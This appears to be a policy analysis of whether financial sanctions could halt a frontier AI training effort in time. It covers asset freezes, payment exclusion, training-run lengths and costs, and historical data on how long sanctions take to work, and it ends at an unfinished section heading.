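# Whether financial sanctions act fast enough to stop a frontier AI training effort

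## What financial sanctions can do to an AI developer, and what "in time" means

Financial sanctions freeze a target's assets or cut it off from banks, payments, loans and investors. Governments have used them against states, companies, banks and individuals, usually to force a change of policy or deprive an activity of money. Recent proposals for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every task that matters, often make economic sanctions the first penalty for a country or company that continues developing it.

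Suppose such a halt is in force. A group of states (the halt coalition) has stopped training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, but a developer based in a non-member state has not. The developer owns its chips, has a data centre and staff, and has begun a training run, the continuous computation that produces one model. The coalition finds out and freezes the developer's money. Whether the developer can still finish the model depends on how the freeze affects the training effort, which is the whole programme around the run: chips, data centres, staff, experiments and the further training that follows. A freeze can disrupt the effort by blocking payments for salaries and electricity, which are due every month, but it has much less effect on the use of chips the developer has already paid for.

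### How each measure reaches its target

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, calls an asset freeze "blocking". As soon as OFAC lists a person or company, nobody under US jurisdiction may transfer, withdraw or otherwise deal in that party's property. The owner keeps title to the property but cannot use it. A bank that holds such funds moves them into an interest-bearing account from which only OFAC can authorise withdrawals, according to OFAC's *How do I block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002), and reports the freeze within ten business days. Americans generally may not deal with the listed party at all, so a US cloud company that rented it chips would also have to stop. That is probably the fastest way for a freeze to affect a training run, but it works only if the developer rents from a company within the coalition's reach.

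Under OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)*, the freeze also covers any company in which listed parties together own half or more, even if that company appears on no list. The rule applies to indirect ownership too. If a listed developer owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, the freeze covers B, although the developer's share of B works out to only 25%. Control without ownership does not trigger the automatic freeze, so if a developer ran its data centre through a company in which it held 49%, that company would stay outside the freeze until OFAC listed it by name, which takes a further decision and more time. A freeze does not reach money that no bank or person in the coalition holds. A developer's runway is how long it can pay its bills from money that sanctions cannot reach, so a year's costs held in local currency at a local bank give it a runway of a year.

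Exclusion from payment systems affects an AI developer indirectly, through its bank. The best-known case involves Swift, a messaging service that banks use to send each other standardised payment instructions. *Russia's war on Ukraine* (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022) describes it as the basis for most global financial transactions. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a European Union regulation barred messaging providers from serving certain Russian banks, and Swift (2022) told its customers that, as a company under Belgian law, it had to obey. Those banks' clients lost the normal way of paying abroad, while clients of other Russian banks kept it. The EU spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because they handled most payments for its gas and oil imports, the news site MyJoyOnline reported. A country outside the coalition that sells something the coalition badly needs might well keep a bank connected for the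 same reason. A developer can also pay the local power company in local currency without using Swift.

An investment ban forbids investors to buy the developer's shares or debt. It does not have to freeze the developer's property. OFAC keeps separate lists of parties whose property is not frozen but with whom Americans may not do certain kinds of business. Under a ban on new investment, the developer can still spend the money it already has, so the ban's effect depends on when the developer next needs to raise funds. It would have very little effect for a long time on a company that closed a large funding round last month.

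All these measures bind people and firms inside the coalition. Secondary sanctions are penalties that a government threatens against third-country banks or firms that keep dealing with the target. In a 2024 advisory, OFAC (2024) warned foreign banks that if they handle a significant transaction for Russia's military-industrial base, or provide it with any service, they risk having their own assets frozen or losing their correspondent accounts in the United States, which give them access to dollar payments. A bank with much international business would readily give up one customer to keep that access.

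### Why banks leave early

Banks often stop dealing with a sanctions target before the law requires it. Verdier (2023) argues in *Sanctions Overcompliance* that this is a rational response to rules whose scope is unclear. When the United States sanctioned Sberbank's chief executive in March 2022, the bank itself was under narrower restrictions, and it was unclear which dealings with Sberbank his involvement made illegal. Banks have also learned that it is risky to do everything they think the rules allow. Several foreign banks paid large fines for removing identifying details from dollar payments, even though they told American authorities that they had already checked those payments and only wanted to avoid needless delays.

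Verdier adds more mundane motives for dropping a customer. A customer who is lawful today may be on the sanctions list next month, so it is cheaper to leave now than to break contracts later. When several countries' rules cover one payment, the bank follows the strictest. Checking each of a risky customer's transactions costs more than the customer brings in. Some firms also do not want to be associated with a sanctions target. By one count, more than 1,200 companies left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, many with no legal duty to do so.

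This matters a lot for speed, since a nervous bank can act on the prospect of a listing. But the effect is uneven. OFAC's examples of high-risk institutions include a medium-sized bank that opens an office in Russia and advertises there to pick up business that more cautious banks have dropped. A developer needs only a bank or two with little dollar business to lose. The non-member's government can also push back. Russia threatened to seize the assets of foreign companies that closed their Russian business, though Verdier thinks such threats may equally make firms hurry to leave before they take effect.

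### Export controls are a different instrument

Many of the measures people call "sanctions" on AI companies are export controls, which ban the sale of goods, software or technology or require a licence for it. They restrict a company's supplies rather than its money. The best-known example is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, which the department usually refuses. A company on the list may struggle to buy American chips, but it can still hold dollars, borrow and pay its staff unless some other measure stops it. Commerce runs these controls, while OFAC, part of the Treasury, administers financial sanctions under separate rules. OFAC reminds banks that an OFAC licence does not exempt anyone from Commerce's export regulations.

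The distinction matters for timing because an export control starts to hurt a developer when its chips and spare parts become too few or too old, while a financial sanction starts to hurt when the developer runs short of money it can access. A developer with a large compute stockpile (the AI chips it already holds when sanctions begin) can start a training run under either. If a company stopped work within weeks because a supplier withheld components, its case is therefore weak evidence about how fast a frozen bank account would have stopped it.

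### What the sanction is for

In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk distinguish three purposes of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain its ability to act, and to signal a norm to the target or to others who might be tempted to copy it. When sanctioning an AI developer, the coalition may want to change the developer's decision, remove an input the developer needs, or deter other developers.

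Sanctions can in principle change a decision in a day, because the developer's leaders, or the government above them, need only conclude that continuing isn't worth it. But this is also the aim that fails most often. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that United Nations targeted sanctions succeeded in coercing a change of behaviour about 10% of the time, against 27% for constraining or signalling. These figures don't measure speed, and they apply only loosely to companies, since 59% of the episodes involved armed conflict, according to Eckert's testimony to the US Senate on the same body of research. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also find that targets with a strong ideology, or in a struggle for survival, are very hard to coerce. This seems relevant to AI because a government that believes the first superintelligence will permanently settle the balance of power may see itself in that position.

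Cutting off an input doesn't slow the target until its stock of that input runs out. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that sanctions are most effective when they are unexpected, because a target that expects them stockpiles, finds substitutes and reduces its dependence on foreign capital. A halt agreement that names sanctions as the penalty may therefore deter some developers, but it also gives the others a reason to build up cash and chips beforehand.

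Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have been ineffective at halting those already under way. His later *Stopping the Bomb* is less pessimistic about ongoing programmes, and uses the cases of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France to examine how the United States can compel a reversal. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warns that the threat of sanctions loses force once governments expect to be punished even if they comply. If the nuclear pattern holds for AI, sanctions might deter many countries from starting a frontier AI effort but do nothing to stop a developer whose training run has already begun.

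### The five stages of delay

The time between the start of forbidden training and the moment a sanction slows it has five stages:

1. Detection: the coalition learns that the training is going on.
2. Political decision: its members agree on a measure.
3. Legal implementation: the measure takes legal force, including any wind-down period in which banks may finish existing business.
4. Economic effect: the sanction harms the target's income, currency or access to finance.
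5. Programme effect: the harm delays or reduces the training itself.

The test for whether a sanction comes in time is then

detection + decision + implementation + economic effect + programme effect < time until the model exists

with both sides counted from the start of the forbidden training. The right-hand side is the response window, the time others have to act after a forbidden advance begins and before it succeeds. Its length depends on how long training runs last, which is a matter of months rather than years.

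Detection may be the stage whose duration is hardest to bound. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, in which case investigators can't trace them through financial intelligence or supply-chain data. The time needed for a political decision depends on how many parties are involved. Many American programmes require the Treasury to consult the State Department and the Attorney General before it lists anyone, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*. In a coalition, governments also have to bargain with each other.

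Legal implementation is easier to measure, and it can be quick. An American freeze takes legal effect immediately. The EU's Swift regulation was dated 1 March 2022, and Swift disconnected the seven banks on 12 March, after a ten-day wind-down. Ten days is a tolerable delay when a training run lasts several months. The bigger problem with a wind-down is the warning it gives, because the banks' clients can use those days to pay suppliers in advance or move money elsewhere.

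Observers most easily overlook the gap between economic effect and programme effect. A currency can fall by half, or a company can lose most of its foreign revenue, while training continues untouched, because whoever controls the remaining money can fund the programme first and let everything else go short. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe authoritarian governments doing something similar on a national scale, shifting losses onto opponents and rewarding supporters. When the programme is protected in this way, the delay before any programme effect has no upper limit, and saving time at the earlier stages cannot compensate. The programme effect can also come first. If a foreign cloud provider cuts off a developer in the middle of a run, the run stops that day, before anyone's accounts show a loss. Stages can also overlap, as when banks leave while governments are still negotiating. Simply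 adding up the delays at each stage therefore gives a total that is slightly too high where banks are nervous, and far too low where the programme has first call on the money.

### Why a late sanction is hard to make good

Most sanctions still have some effect if they come late. An embargo that arrives a year late, for example, still makes the second year of a war more expensive. Sanctions on an AI developer lose most of their effect once the model is trained, because almost all of the expense comes before then. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips used for AI) to train, but can then run on only a few. Running the model therefore costs far less, so a freeze that might have cut off the money for training would do little to stop the developer from using the finished model.

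Taking the model away once it has been trained is no easier. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. For the top openly published models, this file is around one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies in many places, because developers spread the weights across many chips and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. A developer that gave in to sanctions and deleted every copy could not prove this to a suspicious coalition. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model (one that could cause large-scale harm, or help to build a model that could) as almost impossible to reverse. The coalition would have to watch every small cluster able to run the model, which is much harder than watching the few large ones able to train it.

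Sanctions imposed after a model has been trained could still limit the scale on which its developer uses it, though they could not undo its creation. One copy runs on a few chips, but a developer that wants to serve millions of users, or put thousands of copies to work on AI research, needs a great many chips and must pay for their power and upkeep. Barnett concedes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a large amount of computation at the time of use, that use may be possible only on big clusters, which are easier to find. He also notes that the sharp contrast between training and running a model is a feature of current methods and may become less sharp.

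The checkpoints also make the deadline earlier than it looks. If the coalition interrupts a run that is nine-tenths complete, the developer still has a nearly finished model, which may already be capable enough to matter and which it can continue training later. Barnett stresses that the field cannot predict a system's capabilities before training, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. So the coalition has to estimate both sides of the test, and a sanction timed to take effect just before the planned end of a run may be too late.

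## How long a frontier training run takes once the chips are in place

Most of the large training runs with a known length have lasted about three months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and cost of AI models, lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023), 89 for the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models (2024) and 90 for Grok 3 (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020. Some smaller models have taken longer than any of these, often because the developer had few chips. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days and LG trained EXAONE 4.0 for 133, although each model used roughly a hundredth of the computation that went into Grok 3.

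Frontier training runs have been getting longer. In Epoch AI's *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) looked at 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest of their day and whose training time they could estimate. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). They don't expect this to continue for long, because they calculate that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. Their central estimate is that the trend reaches that limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

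### Why very long runs rarely pay

The nine-month limit comes from a simple model that Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, set out. A developer wants the most computation per dollar by a deadline T, and has to choose a date S on which to buy chips and start. Computation is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Chips improve at a rate g a year, so a dollar spent on chips at time S buys H₀e^(gS) FLOP per year of use, and the developer has T − S years in which to use them. The total per dollar is

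F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting makes the chips better but leaves less time to run them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length for the run:

T − S = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.281 for hardware alone, which makes the best run about 3.6 years long. But a developer that starts later can also use better algorithms and may have a larger budget, and the simplest version of the model adds these growth rates together. Adding 0.54 for algorithms and 1.03 for budgets brings g to 1.85, which shortens the best run to six and a half months.

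Emberson and Edelman leave out growing budgets, because a developer can spend new money on extra chips in the middle of a run. They use newer estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves by a factor of 1.35. The natural logarithms of these rates sum to 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months (their interval is 6.1 to 14.2). In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips during the run but must keep the training method it started with. With the older growth rates, this case gives 10.2 months.

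This is a poor description of how developers decide. A check of the model against 95 past runs found that the average run used chips about two and a half years behind the newest. It also found that longer runs generally got more computation per dollar, which suggests that developers could have gained by training for even longer. New chips arrive in jumps every year or two, so a delay of a few months often gains nothing. The model also leaves out the value that chips keep after the run. But the longest run in the sample lasted six months, which is within every version of the limit except the shortest. The limit seems about right even if the reasoning behind it is weak, perhaps because developers are afraid of releasing an AI model after their competitors do.

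A halt would weaken both reasons for stopping at nine months, which are that chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer outside the halt coalition that can't buy better chips wouldn't get better hardware by waiting. Its best run length would rise to about eleven months if algorithms still improved threefold a year, and to two and a half years if they improved only 50% a year because laboratories in the coalition had stopped publishing. A developer with few chips might then train for much longer than anyone does today, which would give sanctions more time. But a developer that expects to be cut off has a strong reason to finish early. Three to nine months seems a sensible planning range for the run itself.

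### From chips to days

The length of any particular run follows from four numbers:

days = FLOP needed / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Peak speed is the maximum number of FLOP per second a chip can perform. For the H100, the Nvidia chip used in many of the large runs of 2024 and 2025, it is just under 10^15 in the number format developers commonly use for training. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, which is always well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

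A developer with 100,000 H100-class chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, can perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, per day at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take this developer about 133 days.

Musk's announcements suggest that the main phase of Grok 3's training took about four months at most. At the start of September 2024, he announced that xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s had come online (Fortune, 2024). The following January, he announced that the main phase was over, with ten times the computation of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch's table of run lengths has an estimate about a month lower, 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which would need utilisation of about 45%.

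| Model | Released | Chips | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 25,000 A100s | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | about 20,000 GPUs | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 40,000–100,000 H100s | 90–165 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 100,000 H100s | 90 | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | unknown | unknown | about 5 × 10^26 |

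The figures for GPT-4.5 are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred the cluster's size partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. But even the smallest cluster and shortest run in Epoch's range would produce about twice the listed FLOP at 40% utilisation. Either the chips were idle much of the time or the FLOP estimate, which Epoch rates as low-precision, is too low.

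Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, but it doesn't say how long the run lasted. If xAI had used 200,000 chips continuously, the run would have taken 51 days. With 100,000 chips, it would have taken 103 days. In July 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Newer models may well have used more computation, but their developers have published too little to be sure.

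Utilisation can affect the length of a run as much as the number of chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35% in the main phase of training for two Chinese developers, partly because their chips have slower memory and connections than the H100. It assumes 20% or less for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. At 20% throughout, the 133-day run would take 266 days. A non-member with plenty of chips but slow networking between them could therefore need most of a year, which would give the coalition twice as long to act.

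So far developers have mostly used additional chips to train bigger models in about the same time. xAI had four times as many chips for Grok 3 as OpenAI had for GPT-4, and better ones, yet the two runs differed in length by only a few days. A developer that wants to go only slightly beyond a frontier frozen by a halt could instead use additional chips to finish sooner. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is enough in principle to repeat Grok 3's computation in eight days. No developer could put its whole fleet on one run, since the chips are in many places and also serve customers. Even so, a response window based on past run lengths is probably too long for a developer with a very large compute stockpile.

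### Before the run: building the cluster

If the developer still has to build its data centre, the coalition has more time. xAI reports in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built Colossus, the cluster behind Grok 3, in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. Doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips took 92 days. The whole project, from breaking ground in May 2024 to the doubled cluster in February 2025, took 276 days. Much of the 122 days went on preparing the site. Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computers, cites Nvidia as saying that training started 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived.

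Colossus was built unusually quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data centre of its size typically takes one to two years, and that buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year. Sites that draw a gigawatt, several times what Colossus drew, take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI dates these projects from satellite images and permits, and by default assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. A coalition could use the same signs to track a site's progress.

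A financial sanction can also disrupt the most during construction, when the developer pays for nearly everything and still owes money to chip suppliers, builders and equipment makers, many of them probably foreign. A freeze two months into construction might stop the project outright, but by two months into the training run the developer has already paid most of its bills. The 19-day figure suggests that a developer with a powered building and stockpiled chips could be training within three weeks.

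### What the developer still has to pay

If the 100,000-chip cluster draws 150 MW, a 133-day run uses about 479,000 megawatt-hours (150 × 24 × 133). At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $34 million. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch's work on lead times. Even if this cluster's hardware cost half as much, the electricity would come to less than 1% of what the developer had already spent.

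Both assumptions hold up reasonably well. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch starts with an H100's maximum of 700 watts, doubles it to cover other server and network equipment, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that average use is three-quarters of the peak. This gives about 128 MW for 100,000 chips. Epoch uses higher electricity prices, between $80 and $200 per megawatt-hour, which would put the bill at $38 million to $96 million, but even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of the chips.

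Wages may well cost more than power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. Training accounted for $4.1 billion and running models for customers another $2.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for wages, offices, marketing and everything else. A developer that only wants to finish a run needs far fewer people. Five hundred staff at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $91 million over the 133 days.

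Electricity brings the total to about $125 million, or $28 million a month. A developer with $340 million that the coalition can't freeze could therefore cover its costs for about a year, nearly three times the length of the run. If it bought its chips with foreign loans, a freeze may leave it with more cash for a while, because the freeze blocks repayments to lenders in the coalition and gives the developer a justification for not making them.

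A sanctioned developer would find it harder to keep its staff than its electricity supply. A US freeze would require American engineers to leave, and others might follow if they wanted to work abroad later. Many AI researchers also hold shares in their employer, which become much less attractive once foreign investors can't buy them. Losing a few dozen key people during a run could delay it by weeks. This is one of the more plausible ways for a freeze to slow training quickly, though it works much less well against a developer whose staff are local and see the project as a national duty.

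### Broken chips and old chips

Large clusters break down often. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, a language model Meta released in 2022. Its engineers couldn't keep training running on 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time because so many faults needed manual attention. After each failure, engineers restart from the last checkpoint. The main effect is lost time, and the utilisation figure already includes some of it.

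Without replacements the cluster slowly shrinks, but the loss over one run is small. If 10% of chips failed permanently each year and the developer had no spares, the 133-day run would take about two and a half days longer. With 30% failing each year, it would take about eight days longer. A developer can also set aside a few thousand chips as spares at the start, or take parts from servers it no longer needs.

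Other components could be more troublesome, because a failed pump or network switch can idle many working chips and a developer may keep fewer spares of those. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* describes servers built on trays that technicians can pull out for repair without removing the whole machine from the rack. This makes repairs quick if the parts are in stock. Having them in stock depends much more on export controls and the developer's preparation than on its access to money.

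Chips become outdated even more slowly. Epoch AI measured how long each design of AI chip stayed in use at the frontier, from its release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. For the five designs since 2017 that were no longer used at the frontier, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5. Developers had stopped using these chips because better ones were available, not because they had worn out. A developer under embargo might be unable to switch, so it would probably keep using its old chips for longer. They would put it behind its competitors only after a few years, long after the run had ended.

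### Rented chips and borrowed money

A developer that rents its chips pays far more during the run than one that owns them. The 133-day run uses 319 million chip-hours. At about $2 an hour, in the middle of the range Epoch used for Grok 4, renting costs $640 million, or $144 million a month, while an owner pays less than $8 million a month for electricity. The renter has to keep finding this money throughout the run and, more importantly, its supplier can switch off the service.

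Epoch reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, rents all the computing power for its research, according to Denain and Wu. By contrast, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of computing hardware. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, builds its own data centres and rents out some of the capacity to others, including Anthropic.

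Renting can also make a developer depend on one company for several things. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If such a company stopped dealing with a developer, the developer would lose an investor, the chips it rents and a large part of its sales on the same day.

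If the United States joined a halt, however, it could order OpenAI to stop without using financial sanctions. If it stayed out, most of OpenAI's suppliers would also be beyond the coalition's reach. Sanctions would threaten a developer in a non-member state that rents computing power from a coalition company, but that developer could anticipate this and move to a domestic provider.

A renter's run may also be shorter. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer with access to a large cloud has good reason to wait, then use many more chips for a brief period just before its deadline. This is easy for small models. According to Epoch's work on lead times, anyone can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice, enough for a run of around 10^24 FLOP, about the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Frontier runs are much harder to do this way, because few providers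 have 100,000 connected chips to spare, and a customer renting that many would be conspicuous.

Outside capital matters over a longer period. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's forecast cash burn near $280 billion by 2030. A company with such plans needs investors, and an investment ban would force it to scale the plans back drastically, starting with whatever it hadn't yet bought. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) observes that developers now plan data centres costing far more than the developers earn in profit. A data centre cancelled today would not have started training for another year or two. The run already under way costs so little by comparison that management could easily protect it.

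How long Anthropic could keep paying for compute under sanctions depends heavily on where its money is held. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in autumn 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the cash would pay for more than three years of computing without any revenue. But its spending will rise. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that its five largest supply deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, which would use up the same cash in about fifteen months. If most of the money is in American banks and securities, as seems likely, a freeze by the United States would leave Anthropic able to pay for only weeks of computing,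 however much it has in total.

A state-funded developer would be the hardest for the coalition to stop. It owns its chips, its government can print the currency it uses to pay for power and wages, and $28 million a month is a tiny part of the budget of any country able to build such a cluster. It can keep training for as long as the government is willing to fund it. Sanctions could still persuade the government to stop, but only if they hurt the wider economy enough to change its decision within a few months.

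### The effort lasts longer than the run

Between buying chips and starting a final run, a developer tests ideas on small models, works out which of them still help at larger scale, produces training data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute that year, including around $500 million on final runs.

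These shares measure spending, so they don't translate directly into time. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so the gap between the two in actual computation is smaller. Large companies also run many experiments at once and work on several models in parallel. For a developer with a single cluster, though, the experiments and the final run compete for the same chips. If the 133-day run took 22.6% of the cluster's time, matching MiniMax's share of spending, the whole effort would last about 19 months. With OpenAI's share, it would last nearly four years.

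Few developers would need that long, because many can borrow what others have learned. A company behind the frontier can read papers, train on another model's output, or avoid approaches it knows have failed. Denain and Wu expected such followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are thin evidence either way. The worrying case for a halt is a developer that did its experiments before the agreement was signed and needs only to do the final run.

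Work continues after the main training run. OpenAI probably finished GPT-4.5's main run in September 2024 and released the model in February 2025. For Grok 3 the gap was about six weeks. Part of that time goes on further training, which has become more important. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* says that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its whole development, including experiments. The company was on track to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. A sanction that arrives after the main run could therefore still keep a model from becoming as capable as its developer intended.

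The coalition can use this extra time only once it has detected the effort. A run on 100,000 chips draws as much power as a small city, and the data centre is visible in satellite images. Experiments on a few hundred chips look like ordinary commercial computing, and a developer could spread them across several sites or rent the chips under another company's name. If the coalition detects the effort only when the large cluster starts up, it has just the length of the run, perhaps 133 days, to agree on a sanction and make it work.

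## How quickly sanctions have worked across the recorded cases

If sanctions need years to work, as people often claim, they are too slow to stop a training run that lasts a few months. *Why do sanctions need time to work?* (van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, 1995) reviews writers who compare sanctions to a slow poison and others who expect even tight sanctions to take several years to have an impact. Economics textbooks suggest the reverse, that a sanction does most of its damage at the start and less as the target finds substitutes. The well over a thousand cases that researchers have collected give some support to both views, but the collections mostly record time in years, which is too coarse for judging what sanctions do within months.

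### What the databases count

Most of what researchers know about duration comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a collection of cases that Hufbauer and Schott first published in 1985 and later extended with Elliott and others at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. It has grown from a little over 100 cases to almost 200. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) explains that the compilers give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. A case in which the target complied fully (4) but the sanctions made no significant difference (2) scores 8, so it is a failure. A partial concession (3) to which the sanctions made a partial contribution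 (3) is a success. That threshold is too generous for judging whether sanctions stopped a training effort, because a developer that accepted inspectors but finished its model might well count as a partial success.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions database (TIES), from the political scientist Clifton Morgan and colleagues, also includes threats that the sender never carried out. The Global Sanctions Database is much larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. According to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, this database classifies each finished case as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement or a failure, based on public documents and the sender's announcements. A government lifting a sanction has a reason to call it a success, and Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such announcements when they come after many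 years.

These differences between the databases lead to different success rates. Sanctions succeeded in about a quarter of the cases in the 1990 Peterson edition and about a third of those in later editions. In the Global Sanctions Database, about 40% of the sanctions meant to defend human rights ended in total or partial success. Researchers also dispute individual verdicts. In *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?*, van Bergeijk (2019) points out that the Peterson compilers often changed their coding when they updated the data, so a similar set of cases can give different results in different editions.

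The durations are even less reliable. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk cite a check of the Peterson data which found that rounding overstated the length of nearly 10% of episodes by a factor of four or more. Recording a three-month episode as a full year would produce an error of that size, and a training run lasts about three months. The databases also generally measure how long a sanction stayed in force, not how long it took to work. A sender may take months to lift a sanction after the target gives in, or may lift it because it has lost interest.

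### Early successes and long failures

Summarizing the 1995 findings in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, van Bergeijk writes that two thirds of successful sanctions reached their goal within three years, while two thirds of the failures lasted longer than that, often much longer. In the original article, more than half of the successes took two years or more, and about one in three failures lasted a year or less. These fractions must be rough, because they leave almost no failures that lasted between one and three years. Biersteker and van Bergeijk put about 40% of successes in the first year.

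If a third of all sanctions succeed, these figures mean that out of every 100 episodes, about 22 succeed within three years and 11 succeed later, while about 22 fail within three years and 44 fail later. Half of the episodes that end within three years are therefore successes, compared with one in five of the longer ones. Only about 13 of the 100 succeed in the first year.

A few sanctions worked almost at once. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk list the League of Nations' measures against Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, and American measures against the Netherlands in 1948, South Korea in 1975 and El Salvador in 1987. In each case the target was much weaker than the sender, which is unlikely to be true of a country that can build a frontier training cluster. American sanctions on Cuba, by contrast, began in 1960 and are still in force.

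Sanctions meant to change a country's nuclear policy are probably the closest precedent for a halt, because they also target one technical programme. *Sanctions against Iran* (van Bergeijk, 2015) reports 21 such cases in the Peterson data, of which six succeeded. The median duration was one year for the successes and four years for the failures. The paper found no statistically significant difference between these cases and other sanctions after controlling for trade, duration, political stability and the sender's reputation. Six successes are very few, and the durations are coarse enough that some may have taken only a few months. But if a year is typical, sanctions are far too slow for AI. A nuclear programme usually takes many years, so a sanction that works after one can still come in time, whereas a developer with 100,000 chips could finish two 133-day training runs in that year and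 be well into a third.

In the Global Sanctions Database, sanctions that began in the 1950s and have since ended lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with about nine for those from the 1960s and 2.7 for those from the 2010s. Much of this decline comes from leaving out sanctions that are still running. A sanction from 2015 is counted only if it ended within about eight years, so the average for the 2010s excludes the long ones.

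The figures also don't show that speed makes sanctions succeed, because a sender normally lifts its sanctions once the target gives in, while failed sanctions can go on for as long as the sender likes. Statistical studies have tried to separate cause from effect and have reached opposite conclusions. *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues, 2021) corrected for journals' preference for striking results and found that duration no longer had a significant effect. Demena and van Bergeijk made a similar correction four years later and found that shorter sanctions did succeed more often. Their extended version of the earlier dataset still included no study published after 2018, so the different result probably comes more from the statistical method than from new evidence.

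Trade ties and the use of financial sanctions may matter more to success than how long sanctions last. Van Bergeijk's column gives a success rate of 50% where trade with the sender was worth at least 10% of the target's GDP, and 20% where it was worth less than 2%. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a study of the Global Sanctions Database in which targets were more likely to comply with financial sanctions than with trade sanctions. These results are encouraging for a coalition that includes the target's main trading partners and banks, though neither shows how soon the target complied.

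### Why waiting can help or hurt

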